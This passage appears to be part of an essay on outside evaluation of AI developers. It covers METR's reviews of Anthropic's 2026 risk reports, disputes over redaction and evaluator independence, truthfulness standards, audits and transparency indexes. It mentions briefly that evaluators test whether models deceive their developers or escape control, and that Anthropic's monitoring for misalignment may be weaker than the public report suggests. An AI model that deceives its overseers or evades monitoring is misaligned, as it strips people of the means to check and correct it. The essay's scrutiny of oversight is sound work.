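Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against their developer's intentions. Anthropic also wrote an internal version containing evidence it withheld from the public. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, read that version for their short *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

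They thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

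Readers of the review learn that the missing examples count against the monitoring, but they can't judge how much. They have to rely on METR's reading, which is still much better than having only the company's account.

This review took place under an older agreement. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, without the access METR later received, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

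METR had better access in its later work, but the redactions were heavier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

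The question of speed also shows how a true statement can give readers the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and internal versions of the August report. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the internal version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

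The estimate of 1.97 is below 2, so the public statement may well have been correct. But it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

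Outsiders can also catch simple mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, from February, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with that report's conclusion too because of evidence that had appeared since, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

### Redaction and independence

Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help people misuse AI, and other information, such as details of training or computing power, because it is commercially sensitive. It told METR that the redactions in the October assessment were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is sensible, particularly if one worries about AI advancing too quickly, because a description of which research methods worked best would be valuable to a competitor and perhaps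 dangerous in general.

Anthropic decides what falls under these headings, and a detail that is useful to a competitor can also embarrass the company. METR's right to report that a redaction mattered makes abuse harder to hide, but it doesn't let readers see what was removed. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the company's management can compare them with the published version. But the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

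Evaluations inside AI companies can be published without heavy redaction. In early 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, no company's redactions removed information important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Constantin (2026) describes this as one of seven principles in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is justified for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But if a model repeatedly gave wrong drug doses, publishing at once would help patients protect themselves, while a delay would mostly benefit the company.

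The case against METR's independence is that it depends on the companies it evaluates and has personal ties to their staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

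METR has repeatedly called Anthropic's arguments inadequate, which is some evidence against the worry that evaluators will go easy on company staff they befriend. But its reviews can't show what METR would do if a harsh finding threatened its access. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can tell its evaluators to leave.

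Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the companies they evaluate and not to depend on them financially. Yet it is paying for an evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*), so Accenture will want the next contract.

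Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. The two also plan a larger assessment in 2027, which gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

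### Dangerous behaviour and ordinary mistakes

These evaluators mainly study whether models deceive their developers, escape control, speed up AI research or help with attacks, and none has the job of measuring how often a chatbot is wrong about medicine, law or travel. The outside tests that OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 covered similar topics, including autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Among the new agreements, Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests for deception probably comes closest to checking factual accuracy, because OpenAI counts fabricated facts and citations as deceptive.

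This is a reasonable priority for people worried about catastrophes. But users could easily be reassured by the companies' promises of independent evaluation about something no independent evaluator has checked.

Apollo's argument for working inside the company also applies less well to ordinary errors. Patients use the released model, which anyone can test from outside, as NewsBench did for political news. But outsiders lack a sample of real conversations and a way to check the developer's AI rater. An evaluator would need these far more than access to unreleased models.

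Such a check would take fairly little work. Suppose OpenAI gave an evaluator 1,000 claims, drawn at random from those its AI rater had accepted as true. At 2.4 minutes per claim, the pace of DeepMind's first-round raters, one person could check them in 40 hours, though specialists checking medical claims would need longer. If the evaluator found 15 false claims, they could estimate that about 1.5% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% range of roughly 0.8% to 2.5%. OpenAI's published rates have no such margin of error.

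The usual reasons for redaction would hardly apply, because an error rate doesn't help a competitor train a model. Privacy is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI could sample only users who let it use their conversations, and it could remove personal details. But removing those details would also hide facts, such as a patient's kidney disease, that determine whether an answer is safe.

### Setting a standard for truthfulness

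Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed a more ambitious solution in *Truthful AI* (2021). Institutions would test AI systems for truthfulness before release and judge complaints about false statements afterwards. The proposed standard is that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this.

The standard doesn't depend on intent, so it avoids the difficulty Walters faced in proving fault. The Oulu trial would probably count as a negligent falsehood, because the model named different cities when asked again and could have detected its own uncertainty. A mistake repeated in every reference book might not count, since the model had no good way to detect the error. Evans and colleagues expect standards to rise as the technology improves, so a falsehood excusable in 2023 could be negligent by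 2026.

They acknowledge that political interests could capture the institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. The proposed legal duty of truth raises the same worry, but a testing body could also do harm without political pressure. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium causes most of them, and the profession took about a decade to accept this. A body that followed expert consensus in 1985 might have marked the correct explanation as false, and every developer that wanted a certificate would have trained its model to repeat the error. The body could reduce this danger by accepting answers that describe a disagreement and publishing its reasons so that others can challenge them.

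Industry could capture a certifying body too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. A certifier that developers can choose and pay would have the same incentive to please its clients.

The third objection is cost. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in 100,000 of them had complained each week, and each complaint had taken an hour to judge, the work would have occupied 125 people full time. A large company or a government could afford that. Complaints would cover only the errors people notice, and testing before release would cover others, but a fixed fee for a thorough test would be much harder for a small developer to pay than for OpenAI. Ferentinos and colleagues point out that outside fact-checking is expensive, and suggest that developers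 who rely on fact-checking organisations should help to fund them.

### Outside audits and public scores

Under more recent proposals, auditors would check companies' practices and claims without deciding what is true in general. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) calls for independent auditors with secure access to non-public information and defines four levels of assurance. These range from examining a company's systems for a limited period to checking continuously with methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A hospital reading an audit would then know how thorough the audit was, which it couldn't learn from a statement that a model has "passed an independent audit".

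Auditors could apply this to accuracy by checking a published hallucination rate against the records behind it. They would need to judge whether the developer had sampled fairly, defined an error clearly and measured what its AI rater missed, without having to take a view on every disputed fact.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, gives a larger role to people outside the company. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. The shared system suits factual errors well, because several developers' models may have learned the same mistake from the same website. A pharmacist who found a wrong dose in one chatbot could alert all the affected developers with one report.

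For now, the public can at least compare how much each developer discloses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about their data, models and effects on users. In the 2025 edition, published that December, the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed many of the questions and some of the companies, so the fall doesn't reflect only a loss of openness. Companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models, which matches the gaps in OpenAI's summary.

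The index gives developers credit for disclosing information, whatever the information shows. A developer that published a carefully measured error rate of 20% would deserve more credit for disclosure than one that kept a 1% rate secret. A hospital choosing between the two would still need to know both rates.
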